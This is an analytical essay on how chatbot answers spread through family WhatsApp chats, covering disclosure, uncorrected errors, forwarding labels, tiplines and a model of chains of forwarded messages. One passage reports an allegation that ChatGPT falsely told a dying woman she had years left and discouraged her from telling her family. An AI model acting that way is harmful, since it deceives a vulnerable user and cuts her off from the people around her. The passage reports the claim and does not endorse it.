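In the marketplace study, readers also formed a worse impression of the profile's owner. A sender may sense that admitting the advice came from a chatbot can look lazy, or careless about a parent's health. This gives the daughter a small reason not to mention the chatbot, even if she does not want to deceive anyone. More likely, she thinks of using it as looking something up, and does not think to say where.

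Her father is unlikely to realise on his own that the answer came from a chatbot. Shulman and colleagues asked people to tell AI-written advice about diabetes and back pain from human advice, and found little evidence that they could. Neither personal experience of the condition nor training in recognising AI text helped. People relied on unreliable signs, more so for diabetes than for back pain. In an earlier study that they cite, people did somewhat better, correctly identifying about 65% of chatbot and human replies to health questions, where guessing would have given 50%. But everyone in these studies knew that some of the text came from AI, and if the daughter has put the answer in her own words, there is no AI prose left to recognise.

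### What a recipient loses when nobody mentions the chatbot

Suppose the father has learned over the years that his daughter is right 19 times out of 20 when she tells him something practical. She then starts sending him chatbot answers without saying where they came from, and one in eight is wrong, roughly the rate for practical voting questions in 2026. Because he judges these answers by her record instead of the chatbot's, he would expect four out of 80 to be wrong, but ten are.

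Disclosure would let him correct that expectation, but on its own it would not help him tell true from false, because it would not show him which ten were wrong.

A father who knows that his daughter got her answer from a chatbot can ask better questions. He could ask what she typed and whether she mentioned his kidneys. He could also ask the chatbot himself and see the caveats she left out, or decide to ask the pharmacist instead. He wouldn't think to do any of this if he believed she knew the answer herself.

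He also can no longer tell whether advice comes from one source or two. Suppose his son sends him the same advice, apparently independently. If each child had a separate source that was wrong one time in eight, and the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only one time in 64. If both asked the same chatbot, the chance that both are wrong could be close to one in eight, because the second answer largely repeats the first. The father sees two people who love him agreeing. If both messages named the chatbot, he might notice that they came from the same source.

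### Why relatives let errors stand

Someone in the family may know that the claim is wrong, but this helps the father only if they say so, and families are often bad at correcting each other.

British research by Andrew Chadwick, Cristian Vaccari and Natalie-Anne Hall on personal messaging found that people often let false claims pass to avoid conflict. In India, age also makes such claims harder to challenge. Sumitra Badrinathan, a political scientist at American University, said in an interview with Masih (2025), *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social*, that "if a parent or uncle forwards something, you don't question it". Research by Malhotra and Pearce, which Badrinathan and her co-authors cite, likewise describes strong norms of deference that discourage young people from confronting adults.

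These findings fit the experiment on sharers. If people judge a claim by the person who sent it, disputing the claim comes close to disputing the person. A cousin who replies "that's wrong" under an aunt's message tells the whole group that the aunt is unreliable, and they will all still see each other at family events. Disclosing that a claim came from a chatbot could make it easier to correct, even if it doesn't make anyone more sceptical of AI. "ChatGPT got that one wrong" is much easier to write than "you got that wrong", because it lets the sender blame the chatbot.

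Corrections from other group members can work. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, report that an earlier experiment by two of them on corrections from other users had positive effects among Indians who lived in cities, spoke English and used the internet. Such experiments measure whether people change their minds after reading a correction. They don't measure whether a younger relative would write one, and the British and Indian evidence suggests that many often would not.

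Close ties also make it easier to correct errors. A relative can see private messages that fact-checkers will never see, knows the person's medical history, and can raise the matter again next week. A correction should gain as much credibility from coming from a trusted daughter as an error does, though Sterrett and colleagues did not test corrections.

### A father who would not be corrected

One well-documented case shows both the advantages and their limits. Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that often moves slowly. In August 2024 his oncologist told him it was time to start treatment. According to *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a New York Times story republished by Malaysia's The Star, Riley came to his next appointment convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare and aggressive complication, and that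 the treatment would make it worse. The oncologist saw no sign of it in his symptoms, blood tests or scans.

Riley had been consulting several AI tools and especially liked Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose and cites its sources. He knew not to rely on AI alone, and he often read the papers Perplexity cited as well as he could without medical training.

He had told his children that treatment was not urgent. His son Ben did not know that the doctor disagreed until the summer of 2025, when he looked at his father's online medical records and found a warning that the time for treatment might be running out. So the family, too, had received the reassuring conclusion from a scientist talking about his own illness, and had heard nothing about Perplexity.

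Ben Riley was unusually well prepared to correct this. He writes a newsletter about how AI works, and his father was one of its first subscribers. In *The role of AI in the death of my father*, Riley recalls that he had spent most of a year talking to his father about how unreliable AI's factual statements are.

On his first attempt, he shouted down the phone that the report could be "riddled with hallucinations" and hung up. His father texted back that the evidence was "crystal clear", attached one of the papers Perplexity had cited, and added, "Here is the 'hallucination'." The paper was real, but Perplexity had misstated its findings, which is harder to spot than an invented reference.

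Ben then checked the report, as chatbot companies tell users to do. He emailed two researchers whose work it cited, and both replied within hours that his father should listen to his oncologist. One of them, David Bond, found that the report relied on studies only loosely related to the question, gave percentages that seemed made up, and summarised his own research in a way he could not recognise.

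According to The Star, Ben rang his father that night and told him that three doctors independently disagreed with the report, but in Ben's own essay, he passed the information on and his father did not respond. Joe Riley agreed to treatment some months later, when his health was failing. By then he was too frail to tolerate it well, and he died shortly before Christmas 2025, with the leukaemia among the official causes.

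Ben Riley does not think AI killed his father, who had long distrusted doctors and dreaded hospitals and might have found other research to justify refusing treatment. Perplexity said it was deeply saddened by the death and committed to improving accuracy.

This case shows that a correction can fail even when it comes from a close and knowledgeable relative who has expert support and months to try, though a single case can't show how often that happens. A father who has only received a text from his daughter, as in the painkiller example, may be easier to correct because he has much less invested in the answer. Joe Riley had asked the chatbot himself, read the papers and staked his own judgement on the result, so blaming the chatbot did not spare his pride. His son's arguments were not wholly wasted, since towards the end of his life Joe began sending him articles and videos about the limitations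 of AI.

A more recent and much less certain story appears in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told Dying Mum She Had 'Years' Left* (2026). It reports a woman's allegation that ChatGPT misread her mother's cancer records, repeatedly suggested that she had years to live, and discouraged her from telling the family how little time she might have. This is one person's accusation, which the report traces to a post on r/antiai, a Reddit forum for critics of AI. If it is accurate, the chatbot harmed the family without its false claims having to reach them, because the mother kept the real prognosis to herself. Relatives can't correct a claim they have never heard, and the daughter says she lost time to say goodbye.

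### Teaching the children in Bihar

The strongest evidence that young people can improve their elders' judgement comes from an experiment by Amar and colleagues in Bihar, India's poorest state. It involved 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages, where hardly any teenagers have phones. Families first signed up for a free course with a government certificate. The researchers then chose about half of the villages at random. Pupils there took four 90-minute classes on health misinformation between November 2023 and March 2024, with homework between classes. Pupils in the other villages took the same number of classes in conversational English. This kept effort and contact with teachers similar in both groups, so that only the subject differed.

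The classes covered the harm false claims do, common biases, and how to check a source. The last class was about relatives. One pupil played a parent who repeats a false health claim at a family dinner, and another had to find a way to respond.

In the weeks after the course, pupils offered it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on telling true information from false and deciding what to share. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about the 63rd percentile. The figure covers everyone in the chosen villages, whether or not they attended. Pupils attended about three of the four classes on average, so the effect of attending all four may be larger. Pupils offered the course also relied less on alternative medicine for serious illnesses and judged sources better, each by 0.21 standard deviations.

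Four months after the course, the researchers phoned 2,059 of the pupils, chosen at random. The improvement in discernment had shrunk, but only to 0.26 standard deviations. The pupils were also 0.31 standard deviations better at judging political news, although the classes had covered only health.

This result is unusual. Amar and colleagues list earlier attempts to teach such skills offline in India that had no effect, including face-to-face tips and a one-hour training session. They think repetition made the difference, along with a classroom setting and the backing of a trusted state agency. Their experiment tested these together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

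In the telephone survey, the researchers also questioned one parent or guardian of each pupil. Parents whose children had taken the misinformation course were better at telling true information from false than parents whose children had learned English. The parents had not attended the classes, and villages were assigned to the courses at random, so the lessons must have reached the parents, most probably through their children.

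It is less clear that the children corrected anyone. Overall, the course did not make pupils more likely to act against misinformation, although boys became more willing to take some demanding steps. Amar and colleagues suggest that conservative expectations of girls held them back. But the homework included family discussions, and pupils took home summary sheets after every class. Parents may have learned from ordinary talk about what their child was studying, which would have spared deferential children from having to tell them they were wrong.

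The children also had the backing of Jeevika, the state agency that offered the course. Parents in the study said they trusted it, and Badrinathan told Masih that people are far more open to a message when they trust the messenger. Ben Riley had also tried to draw on outside authority when he enlisted the two researchers, but his father had already made up his mind. The Bihar pupils, by contrast, brought home a general way of checking claims before any particular claim was in dispute.

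Only 11.5% of these pupils owned a phone and 19% used the internet, so they and their parents probably communicated mostly by talking. A daughter who lives in another city and mainly texts her father has fewer chances to talk with him.

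## How private messaging apps carry false claims

When the daughter sends "you can take both" on WhatsApp, her phone encrypts the message and only her father's phone can decrypt it. WhatsApp delivers the message but cannot read it. This is called end-to-end encryption, and WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta and has more than two billion users, applies it to personal messages by default. It protects information that should stay private, such as an old man's medical details, but it also means that nobody outside the chat can notice if the message is wrong.

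### Why remedies for public feeds don't work in private chats

A company that runs a public feed can rank a false post lower or attach a fact-checker's label to every copy. Strangers can also post replies that later readers will see. PolitiFact received the Instagram post about Grok's nine states because Meta could see the post and pass it on.

Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* that content on WhatsApp spreads mainly because users forward it, and that the most viral items travel almost anonymously, with nothing to show where they began. WhatsApp doesn't rank the messages in a chat, so it can't move a false claim lower, and it can't label the claim because it can't read it. A reply reaches only the group where it's posted. If an aunt forwards a claim to her choir before her nephew corrects her in the family chat, the choir won't see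 his correction.

The company behind an encrypted messaging app can see a message only if a recipient flags it, according to *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, a study of the 2019 Indian election. Flagging helps against abusive strangers, but a father has no reason to report his daughter for passing on a false claim.

European regulators also treat private chats differently from public posts. In January 2026 they put WhatsApp under the EU's stricter rules for very large platforms, but only because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to a wide audience. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) says the rules still explicitly exclude private messaging.

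A phone could check messages for known false claims, since it has to decrypt them anyway. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020) found that people in Brazil and India kept sharing false items in public WhatsApp groups after fact-checkers had debunked them. It proposed that each phone store digital fingerprints (short codes calculated from debunked images) and warn the user when an incoming image matches one. The tipline study estimates that a similar system that also covered text could catch up to 40% of the shares of potential misinformation in public groups, if fact-checkers chose well what to check and worked fast.

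This would work best for a picture that thousands of people forward unchanged. But a chatbot words its answer differently for different people, and the daughter may then reword it. A fact-checker is also unlikely to have examined a claim about the two medicines one man takes.

### WhatsApp's forwarding rules

WhatsApp can't read a message, but it can count how many times people have forwarded it. According to Vaid's *How do Indians navigate WhatsApp misinformation?* (2025), the company began restricting forwards in July 2018, after rumours about child abduction led mobs in India to kill more than a dozen people. MIT Technology Review reports that before then, a user could forward a message to as many as 256 people, who saw no sign that it was a forward.

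WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limits in stages. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) records a six-month test, after which the company limited all users to forwarding a message to five chats at once, starting in January 2019. In April 2020 it announced a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times. In 2022 it also stopped users from forwarding any already forwarded message to more than one group at a time, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits*.

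WhatsApp's forwarding limits depend on a hidden counter. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that each message contains a number that goes up by one whenever somebody forwards it. The number does not identify who wrote or forwarded the message, so the app can apply the limits without the company learning who said what.

| Forwards so far | What the recipient sees | How far the recipient can forward it in one go |
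|---|---|---|
| None (somebody typed or pasted it) | No label | Five chats |
| One to four | "Forwarded" | Five chats, only one of them a group |
| Five or more | "Forwarded many times", with a double arrow | One chat |

A WhatsApp spokesperson described the same labels and the one-group limit to Vaid in April 2025. A determined user can still get around all the limits by forwarding the message again to the next chat.

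The counter measures how many times a message has been forwarded in a chain, not how many people have received it. If the father forwards his daughter's message to 40 relatives, a few at a time, every copy has a count of one. If he instead forwards it only to his brother, who forwards it to one friend, and so on, the stronger label, a double arrow, appears when the message reaches the seventh person, counting the daughter. A message can therefore reach hundreds of people without that label, or get it after reaching only a few.

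WhatsApp also has a shortcut for searching the web for a message's text, but WABetaInfo mentions it only for text messages with the double arrow. Someone who receives a claim on its second or third forward has to think of searching for it on their own.

### How copying resets the count

According to Meta's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*, the app's forwarding label helps people understand that the sender did not write the message. The label doesn't do this the first time someone shares a chatbot's answer. If a daughter copies an answer from ChatGPT and pastes it into WhatsApp, the app treats it as a new message. Her father sees no label, so nothing in the app shows him that she didn't write it herself.

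A man forwards a message containing a false claim to his brother, who sees the label "Forwarded". The brother sends a screenshot of it to a group of old colleagues. Because the screenshot is a new image, its forward count starts at zero and it has no label. Pasting the text into a new message or retyping the claim would have the same result.

Some people deliberately remove WhatsApp's "forwarded" label. Brazilian fact-checkers told Poynter (2018) that users were saving images and videos to their phones and sending them as new messages to avoid it. Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, looked for signs of such copying in about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups devoted to Brazilian politics. Of the duplicates they found of content that WhatsApp had labelled as forwarded many times, 59% lacked the label.

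That figure may overstate deliberate evasion. Some of the unlabelled copies could have been early in a chain, before the fifth forward, and others could have come from people who saved a picture because they liked it. Political groups also attract organised campaigners, whose habits may differ from a family's. But recipients don't see the label whatever the sender's motive, and copying and pasting is an ordinary way to share chatbot answers.

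WhatsApp's spokesperson told Vaid that its forwarding limits had cut the spread of "highly forwarded messages" by more than 70%. But a message that somebody copies and pastes no longer counts as highly forwarded, so part of the drop could reflect people sharing the same claims in other ways.

Since February 2026, members of a WhatsApp group have been able to send a newcomer up to 100 of the group's recent messages, according to *WhatsApp's New Group Feature Explained* (Halder, 2026). A newcomer could therefore see a false answer weeks after someone posted it, even if nobody forwarded it. But if a relative corrected it a few messages later, the newcomer might see the correction too, which rarely happens with a forwarded message.

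Indian users have their own caveat, "forwarded as received". Armaan, a 19-year-old from Mumbai, told Vaid that messages in his family's group would end with this line. Since it is part of the text, it survives copying and pasting, unlike WhatsApp's label. But it doesn't indicate whether the claim is true, and mostly excuses the sender. Armaan asked why anyone would pass on something they didn't fully trust. His family eventually threw him out of the group for pointing out false claims.

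### What people find in donated messages

Researchers can't collect private messages from outside, so they ask users to donate them. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, did this in India, Indonesia and Colombia. Participants chose to share data from their groups through a tool that removed names, phone numbers and email addresses and blurred faces. The tool then kept only messages labeled "forwarded many times". Local coders, some with fact-checking experience, read each message in context and categorized it.

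| | Donors | Viral messages | Share that were misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, June to August 2023 | 31 men from one village | 604 | 26% |
| Indonesia, March to July 2024 | 74 university students | 177 | 30.5% |
| Colombia, February to August 2024 | 75 people, many of them well educated | 610 | 10.5% |

These proportions apply only to viral messages, which are a small fraction of what people send, and the people who donated data are not representative of their countries. For example, no Muslims from the Indian village took part, although much of the false material there was about Muslims.

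Most of the false claims in India were political or religious. In Indonesia, health was a leading subject, and 16 of the 28 viral health posts were false. One recommended raw papaya juice as an instant cure for dengue fever, and another described a student who died after eating instant noodles and then chocolate. A chatbot would probably be more accurate than these posts on ordinary health questions, so sharing its answers might raise the average accuracy of health information in such a group. But 28 posts is a small sample, and no one has compared the two.

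The coders found that group members had challenged at most two of the 275 false items in the three countries, even though fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of the items. This supports the British and Indian research on relatives who did not correct errors. However, the count may make people look more passive than they are, because the coders saw only the ten messages before and after each item and would have missed corrections made later or in private.

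The main limitation for studying family messages is that the tool excluded groups with fewer than six members and did not collect conversations between two people. A daughter's private text to her father, for example, could not have appeared in the data.

Nemani and Garimella's *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* describes a larger collection of more than 5.5 million messages from 4,818 groups, sent between April and September 2024. To gather them, survey teams visited about 100 places in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, and persuaded 3,127 people to donate data. About 1% of the messages had the "forwarded many times" label, so a focus on viral messages would leave out most of the collection.

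Health made up 4.5% of the content. Among the health content, 8.87% of videos had gone viral by this measure, compared with 1.19% of images and 0.75% of text messages. A study of viral messages would therefore miss more than 99% of health texts, the category that includes pasted chatbot answers about health. It would also miss widely shared texts that people copied and pasted instead of forwarding.

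Nemani and Garimella tried using AI models to identify misleading claims in the wider collection, but the models were too unreliable, and human coders often disagreed with each other. So the wider collection can show what subjects people discuss, but not how much of what they say is false.

Matching copies of a message by their content avoids some of the problems with WhatsApp's label. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, by Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, reconstructs how messages spread across about 6,000 Indian groups. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, explains that the data came with digital fingerprints that identify copies even after someone crops an image or slightly changes a text. This method can match a picture that someone saved and resent, but not a claim that someone retold in new words.

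### How much of it comes from AI

The only direct count of AI-made content in these donations dates from 2023. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella examined just over 2,000 viral items that about 400 people in rural India had received between August and October of that year. Fewer than a dozen, about half of one percent, were recognisably AI-made. They were mostly images and videos, including pictures of a grand new railway station in Ayodhya that did not exist in that form. He found no AI-written text.

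People have cited this low figure as a reason not to worry, which was fair for election propaganda in 2023. Garimella argued that India's ruling party already had a large organisation for making and distributing content and did not need AI. But he also said the lack of AI text may have been because AI tools were still poor at Hindi, or because the coders couldn't tell AI text from human text. The first explanation is weaker now, after three years of better models. The second still applies, because an invented fact about a tablet reads like any other sentence and is harder to spot than an odd-looking picture of an invented railway station.

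More recent evidence is indirect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four public web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. Working backwards from its growth rates gives roughly 5% in September 2023, when Garimella's donors were receiving their messages. The share on WhatsApp is probably much lower than on the web, because family messages are mostly people talking to each other. Still, after a fivefold rise on the web, it would be unwise to treat Garimella's 2023 figure as current.

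The number of chatbot answers people paste into private chats is unknown, and fact-checkers' records don't measure it. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, examined 39 AI-generated videos or images in 2025, but that count depends on what its staff chose to check and excludes text.

### What happens when people see fewer rumours

Many claims about harm from private messages assume that seeing false rumours changes what people believe. Ventura and colleagues tested this in Brazil with more than 700 WhatsApp users before the 2022 presidential election. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group turned off automatic downloads of images, audio and video, which carry most of the viral content on WhatsApp in Brazil. The researchers asked this group not to open such files manually and monitored whether they complied. A few days after the election, all participants answered questions about rumours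 and news from the campaign.

Participants who had turned off downloads recalled fewer of the false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations. They also recalled less true news, though the drop was much smaller. But they were no better at judging whether the rumours were true, and the researchers found no change in political polarisation or well-being.

The average hid opposite effects in two groups of users. People who normally received political content on WhatsApp several times a day got better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received any got worse. The researchers do not establish why. Perhaps the first group lost mostly worthless content and the second lost the few useful items they would have received, but subgroup results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them much.

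*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test in India, South Africa and Brazil before elections in 2024, with 2,220 people in the final sample. Some avoided images and videos on WhatsApp for four weeks. Others limited their total time on the app to a few minutes a day (five according to the researchers' slides, ten according to the paper's abstract). A comparison group changed its behaviour for only three days.

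The researchers then showed participants four true headlines and four false ones. Those who had cut back had seen fewer of both kinds and had encountered less uncivil political talk. Once again, they were no better at judging whether the headlines were true, and their political attitudes did not change. Unlike the Brazilians in 2022, they reported feeling better, particularly if they had spent the time offline, according to the abstract of the preprint *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*.

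These results are evidence against the idea that a few weeks of WhatsApp rumours greatly change what voters believe. The two studies agree across three countries, and experiments with Facebook and Instagram have had similar results. The results are weaker evidence about beliefs that build up over years, because four weeks without rumours can't undo the effects of a decade of exposure.

### From political rumours to medical advice

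A false message about medicines can do more harm than a political rumour. People's loyalties already incline them to accept or reject a political rumour, so one more may add little. But a father whose daughter messages him about whether his painkiller interacts with his blood-pressure tablets probably has no opinion on the question. Her message may be the first thing he has ever read about it, and it comes from someone he trusts.

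A false practical claim can do harm if one person believes it once, at the wrong moment, because he can act on it that same evening. By contrast, a voter who believes a false story about a candidate he already disliked will vote as he would have anyway.

The experiments measured averages, which are poor at detecting rare but serious harm. If a false message injured one recipient in a thousand, a study of 700 people could easily include no injuries. The killings in India followed rumours about strangers taking children, though most people who read those rumours hurt nobody. The rumours were closer to practical safety advice than to campaign news.

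The experiments also let through much of what relatives send each other. In the first one, and in the part of the second that restricted images and videos, text messages still arrived as usual, so a pasted chatbot answer would have got through. The time limit did reduce text, but Majumdar and colleagues expected people with only a few minutes to prioritize direct conversations over large groups. If so, a message from a daughter would be among the last things they gave up.

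Other differences make medical claims less dangerous. The father can read the leaflet in the packet or ask a pharmacist, while a voter has no such easy way to check a rumour about corruption. Many false health claims are also harmless unless people rely on them instead of treatment. Raw papaya juice won't hurt most people, but someone with dengue fever who drinks it instead of seeing a doctor is in danger. So the political experiments can't be used to dismiss the harm from false medical messages, and no comparable study has measured that harm.

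### Tiplines

A tipline is a WhatsApp number, usually run by a fact-checking organisation, to which anyone can forward a suspicious message. It lets recipients ask for help without weakening encryption. If the fact-checkers have already checked the claim, the reply can be immediate. By late 2021 WhatsApp listed 54 fact-checking organisations with accounts on the app.

The study of the 2019 Indian election compared messages sent to one tipline with those in large public groups. Of the images shared more than 100 times in the groups, 67% also reached the tipline. Of the most-shared 10% of images, about 80% reached the tipline before they appeared in the groups, which gives fact-checkers a head start.

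The tipline also provided rare evidence about smaller chats. Only a quarter of the 23,597 distinct images people sent in matched images in the public groups, which suggests that people were sharing many of the others one-to-one or in private groups.

Text messages were less likely to reach the tipline, which received only 23% of those shared more than 100 times. One that it did receive told voters missing from the electoral roll to show an identity card and ask for a "challenge vote", and urged readers to share the message with as many groups as possible. People now ask chatbots for this kind of practical voting advice. Fact-checkers might not have seen the message without the tipline, since only 12 of 119 popular texts from the groups matched their published work or the posts it covered.

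The study did not include the fact-checkers' replies, so it can't show whether the replies changed anyone's mind or whether senders shared them with the group. People often wrote again when they hadn't received an answer, which shows that many wanted one.

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened India's specialised tipline for AI content in March 2024, shortly before the general election, to check audio and video that people suspected of being AI-made (World Economic Forum, 2024). BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* reports that Pamposh Raina, who heads the unit, said most of what people flagged came from simple editing. A pasted chatbot answer is text, so it falls outside the unit's remit.

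A tipline also only works if someone is suspicious enough to use it. The father doesn't doubt his daughter's message, and if he did, he would be more likely to call her than to forward it to a fact-checker. A fact-checker couldn't tell him much about his own prescriptions, so he would be better off calling his local pharmacy.

### Chatbots inside the messaging app

So far the daughter has had to move the answer from one app to another. She may no longer need to, because WhatsApp now lists Meta AI, its parent company's chatbot, among its features. If she asks Meta AI about the two medicines, she can send the answer to her father's chat without leaving the app. That makes sharing easier and gives her less time to reconsider.

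Forwarding a chatbot's answer could preserve more information than pasting it. If a daughter uses the forward button to send the answer to her father, and WhatsApp treats it like any other message, he will see "Forwarded" and know that she did not write it. The label alone would not tell him that a chatbot did. A company that runs both the chatbot and the messaging app could add that fact by marking its chatbot's answers at the source, without needing to read anyone's private messages.

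If somebody instead asks a chatbot the question in a group chat, the other members can see the question and the original answer, including any hedges, much as people on X can with Grok's public replies. Someone who knows about the father's kidneys can then point out what the question left out.

AI summaries of unread messages create a different risk because they may leave out a sender's caveats. A daughter may write a message that includes "but check with the pharmacist first", which her father's app then condenses along with 60 others. If the summary dropped her hedge, as a single AI rewrite could in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, her father would miss the warning when he read it. She would still see her full message in the chat and have no reason to suspect that he had read a shorter one.

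## A simple model of how far a false answer travels

The father may forward his daughter's message, and the people who get it from him may forward it again. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many people the mistake reaches and how many of them see a caveat. Nobody has measured the inputs for chatbot answers, so the worked example is illustrative and more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting totals.

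### Building the model

Suppose an asker sends a false answer to m people. Most do nothing with it, and a few pass it on, perhaps to several people at once. Let R be the average number of people each recipient passes it to. If one recipient in ten forwards the answer to eight people, R is 0.8.

The first m recipients pass the answer to mR people, who pass it to mR² people, and so on. As long as R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the rounds add up to a fixed total:

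people reached = m + mR + mR² + … = m / (1 − R)

A shorter derivation gives the same result. If T is the total number of people who get the answer, each of them is either one of the first m or got it from someone else in that total. So T = m + RT, which gives T = m / (1 − R). If R is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until there are no new people left to reach.

Advertisers use this formula too. Harvard Business Review's *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (2007) gives it as N ÷ (1 − R), for an advert that N people see and can share.

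Now suppose that the caveat survives each pass with probability q, and that nobody restores it once it is gone. Of the first m recipients, mq see it. They pass the answer to mqR people, of whom a fraction q see the caveat, and so on:

people reached with the caveat = mq + mq(qR) + mq(qR)² + … = mq / (1 − qR)

Everyone else is an unwarned recipient.

The illustrative example uses m = 6, R = 0.8 and q = 0.35. The value of q is within the range found in the retelling experiments, where 30% to 45% of voice messages mentioned reliability.

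| Round | People reached | With the caveat | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 4 and later | 15.4 | 0.1 | 15.3 |
| Total | 30 | 2.9 | 27.1 |

Rounding makes one row look slightly off. The answer reaches 30 people besides the asker, and about 27 of them never see a warning. Half of the 30 get it in the fourth round or later, when the caveat has almost disappeared. If the only caveat was an interface notice that stayed in the app, q is close to zero and all 30 are unwarned.

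The total of 30 is an average, and few false answers would reach that number. If one recipient in ten forwards the answer, there is a 53% chance that none of the first six people forwards it, and it stops there. The other 47% of answers would reach 57 people on average.

### Comparing three remedies

A company could try to halve the number of fabrications, so that half as many of these chains start. It could try to double q to 0.7, so that the caveat is twice as likely to survive each pass. Or it could try to cut R by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, by making people less inclined or less able to pass answers on. The table gives the number of unwarned recipients per original false answer, with two other starting values of R for comparison.

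| | R = 0.5 | R = 0.8 | R = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.5 | 27.1 | 116.9 |
| Fabrications halved | 4.7 | 13.5 | 58.4 |
| q doubled to 0.7 | 5.5 | 20.5 | 107.5 |
| R cut by a quarter | 7.2 | 12.3 | 18.1 |

Halving fabrications always halves the number of unwarned recipients, but the effect of the other two remedies depends on how long the chains are. When R is 0.95, cutting it by a quarter prevents nearly 85% of unwarned receipts, because most of them come late in long chains. When R is 0.5, there are few late rounds to prevent, and the same cut is the least effective of the three remedies. It is as effective as halving fabrications when R is about 0.77.

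This doesn't make the remedies equally worthwhile at that point, because halving a model's errors and cutting forwarding by a quarter are different tasks that take different resources. The percentages are also arbitrary.

Doubling q helps little in long chains because the caveat has to survive every pass. Even when q is 0.7, the caveat survives three passes only about a third of the time. Increases in q therefore help more when q is already high. In the worked example, raising q from 0.35 to 0.7 spares between six and seven people, whereas raising it from 0.7 to 1 would spare another 20. q would have to reach about 0.86 to match the effect of halving fabrications.

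Cutting R to 0.6 also improves the mix of messages, since the unwarned share of recipients falls from 90% to 82%. The people who still get the answer are on average closer to the asker, so the caveat has had fewer chances to disappear. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2018), in *Learning through the Grapevine*, prove a similar result for messages that can flip between true and false as people relay them. If errors in one direction are commoner than in the other, distant messages drift towards the commoner error whatever the truth is. True messages then outnumber false ones on average, whichever answer is true, only if each person can forward to fewer than

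d* = (1 − 2μ) / [p(1 − μ − ν)]

people. Here μ is the higher error rate per pass, ν is the lower one, and p is the chance that a message gets through each link. With error rates of 10% and 3% and a p of 20%, the cap is 4.6 people. Multiplying that by p gives 0.92, so in the terms used here, the cap keeps R below 0.92.

Such a cap also limits true messages. If one chatbot answer in eight is wrong, and people forward right and wrong answers equally often, then cutting R from 0.8 to 0.6 prevents seven deliveries of a correct answer for each delivery of a false one. Halving fabrications does not reduce the spread of correct answers.

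### If people pass on warned answers less often

So far, people who saw the caveat have been as likely to pass the answer on as people who did not. Suppose instead that warned recipients pass it to 0.4 others on average, while unwarned recipients still pass it to 0.8. Call the numbers of warned and unwarned recipients W and U. Then

W = mq / (1 − 0.4q)

U = (1 − q)(m + 0.4W) / (1 − 0.8)

With m = 6 and q = 0.35, the answer reaches about 25 people, roughly 23 of them unwarned. The version without the caveat now spreads more readily, because each copy of it produces twice as many new copies as one with the caveat. Warned recipients make only 5% of the onward passes, down from 10%.

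The unwarned share of recipients stays at 90% even when warned people pass on fewer messages. There are then fewer warned copies, but also fewer copies that start with a warning and then lose it, and these two effects cancel exactly.

Preserving the caveat matters more when warnings make people less likely to forward the answer. Doubling q now cuts unwarned recipients by 45%, from 22.7 to 12.5, compared with 24% when warnings had no effect on forwarding. That is nearly as good as halving fabrications. The effect is larger because a warning that makes people hesitate protects both the person who reads it and everyone that person would have sent the answer to.

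Warnings may not make people hesitate. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study of AI rewriting, readers were about as willing to share the original hedged text on sweeteners as the assertive version, so the study does not support the assumed gap between 0.4 and 0.8.

### How far shared items travel

The best evidence on R comes from studies of public platforms and marketing campaigns. These studies mostly count the people who shared something or signed up, rather than everyone who saw it. This affects the totals much more than it affects R. If one recipient in ten forwards an answer to eight people, each recipient leads to 0.8 new recipients on average, and each forwarder leads to 0.8 new forwarders.

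Most shared items barely spread. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, traced how seven things spread among millions of users, from news links on Twitter to a paid telephone service. In each case, at least 73% of the chains ended with the person who started them, and fewer than 4% went further than one step. The average chain had between 1.1 and 1.4 people, including the starter. If R were the same at every step, those averages would imply an R between about 0.1 and 0.3.

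Other studies found higher values, but for material that was more likely to spread. *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts, Peretti and Frumin, 2016) followed campaigns that asked people to tell their friends. R was 0.04 for a laundry detergent, 0.58 for a gun-control petition and 0.77 for a hurricane appeal in which a television channel gave a dollar for each participant. For seven adverts that readers of a news site could share, R ranged from 0.51 to 0.97. None of these values reached 1, even though the campaign software was built to make things go viral.

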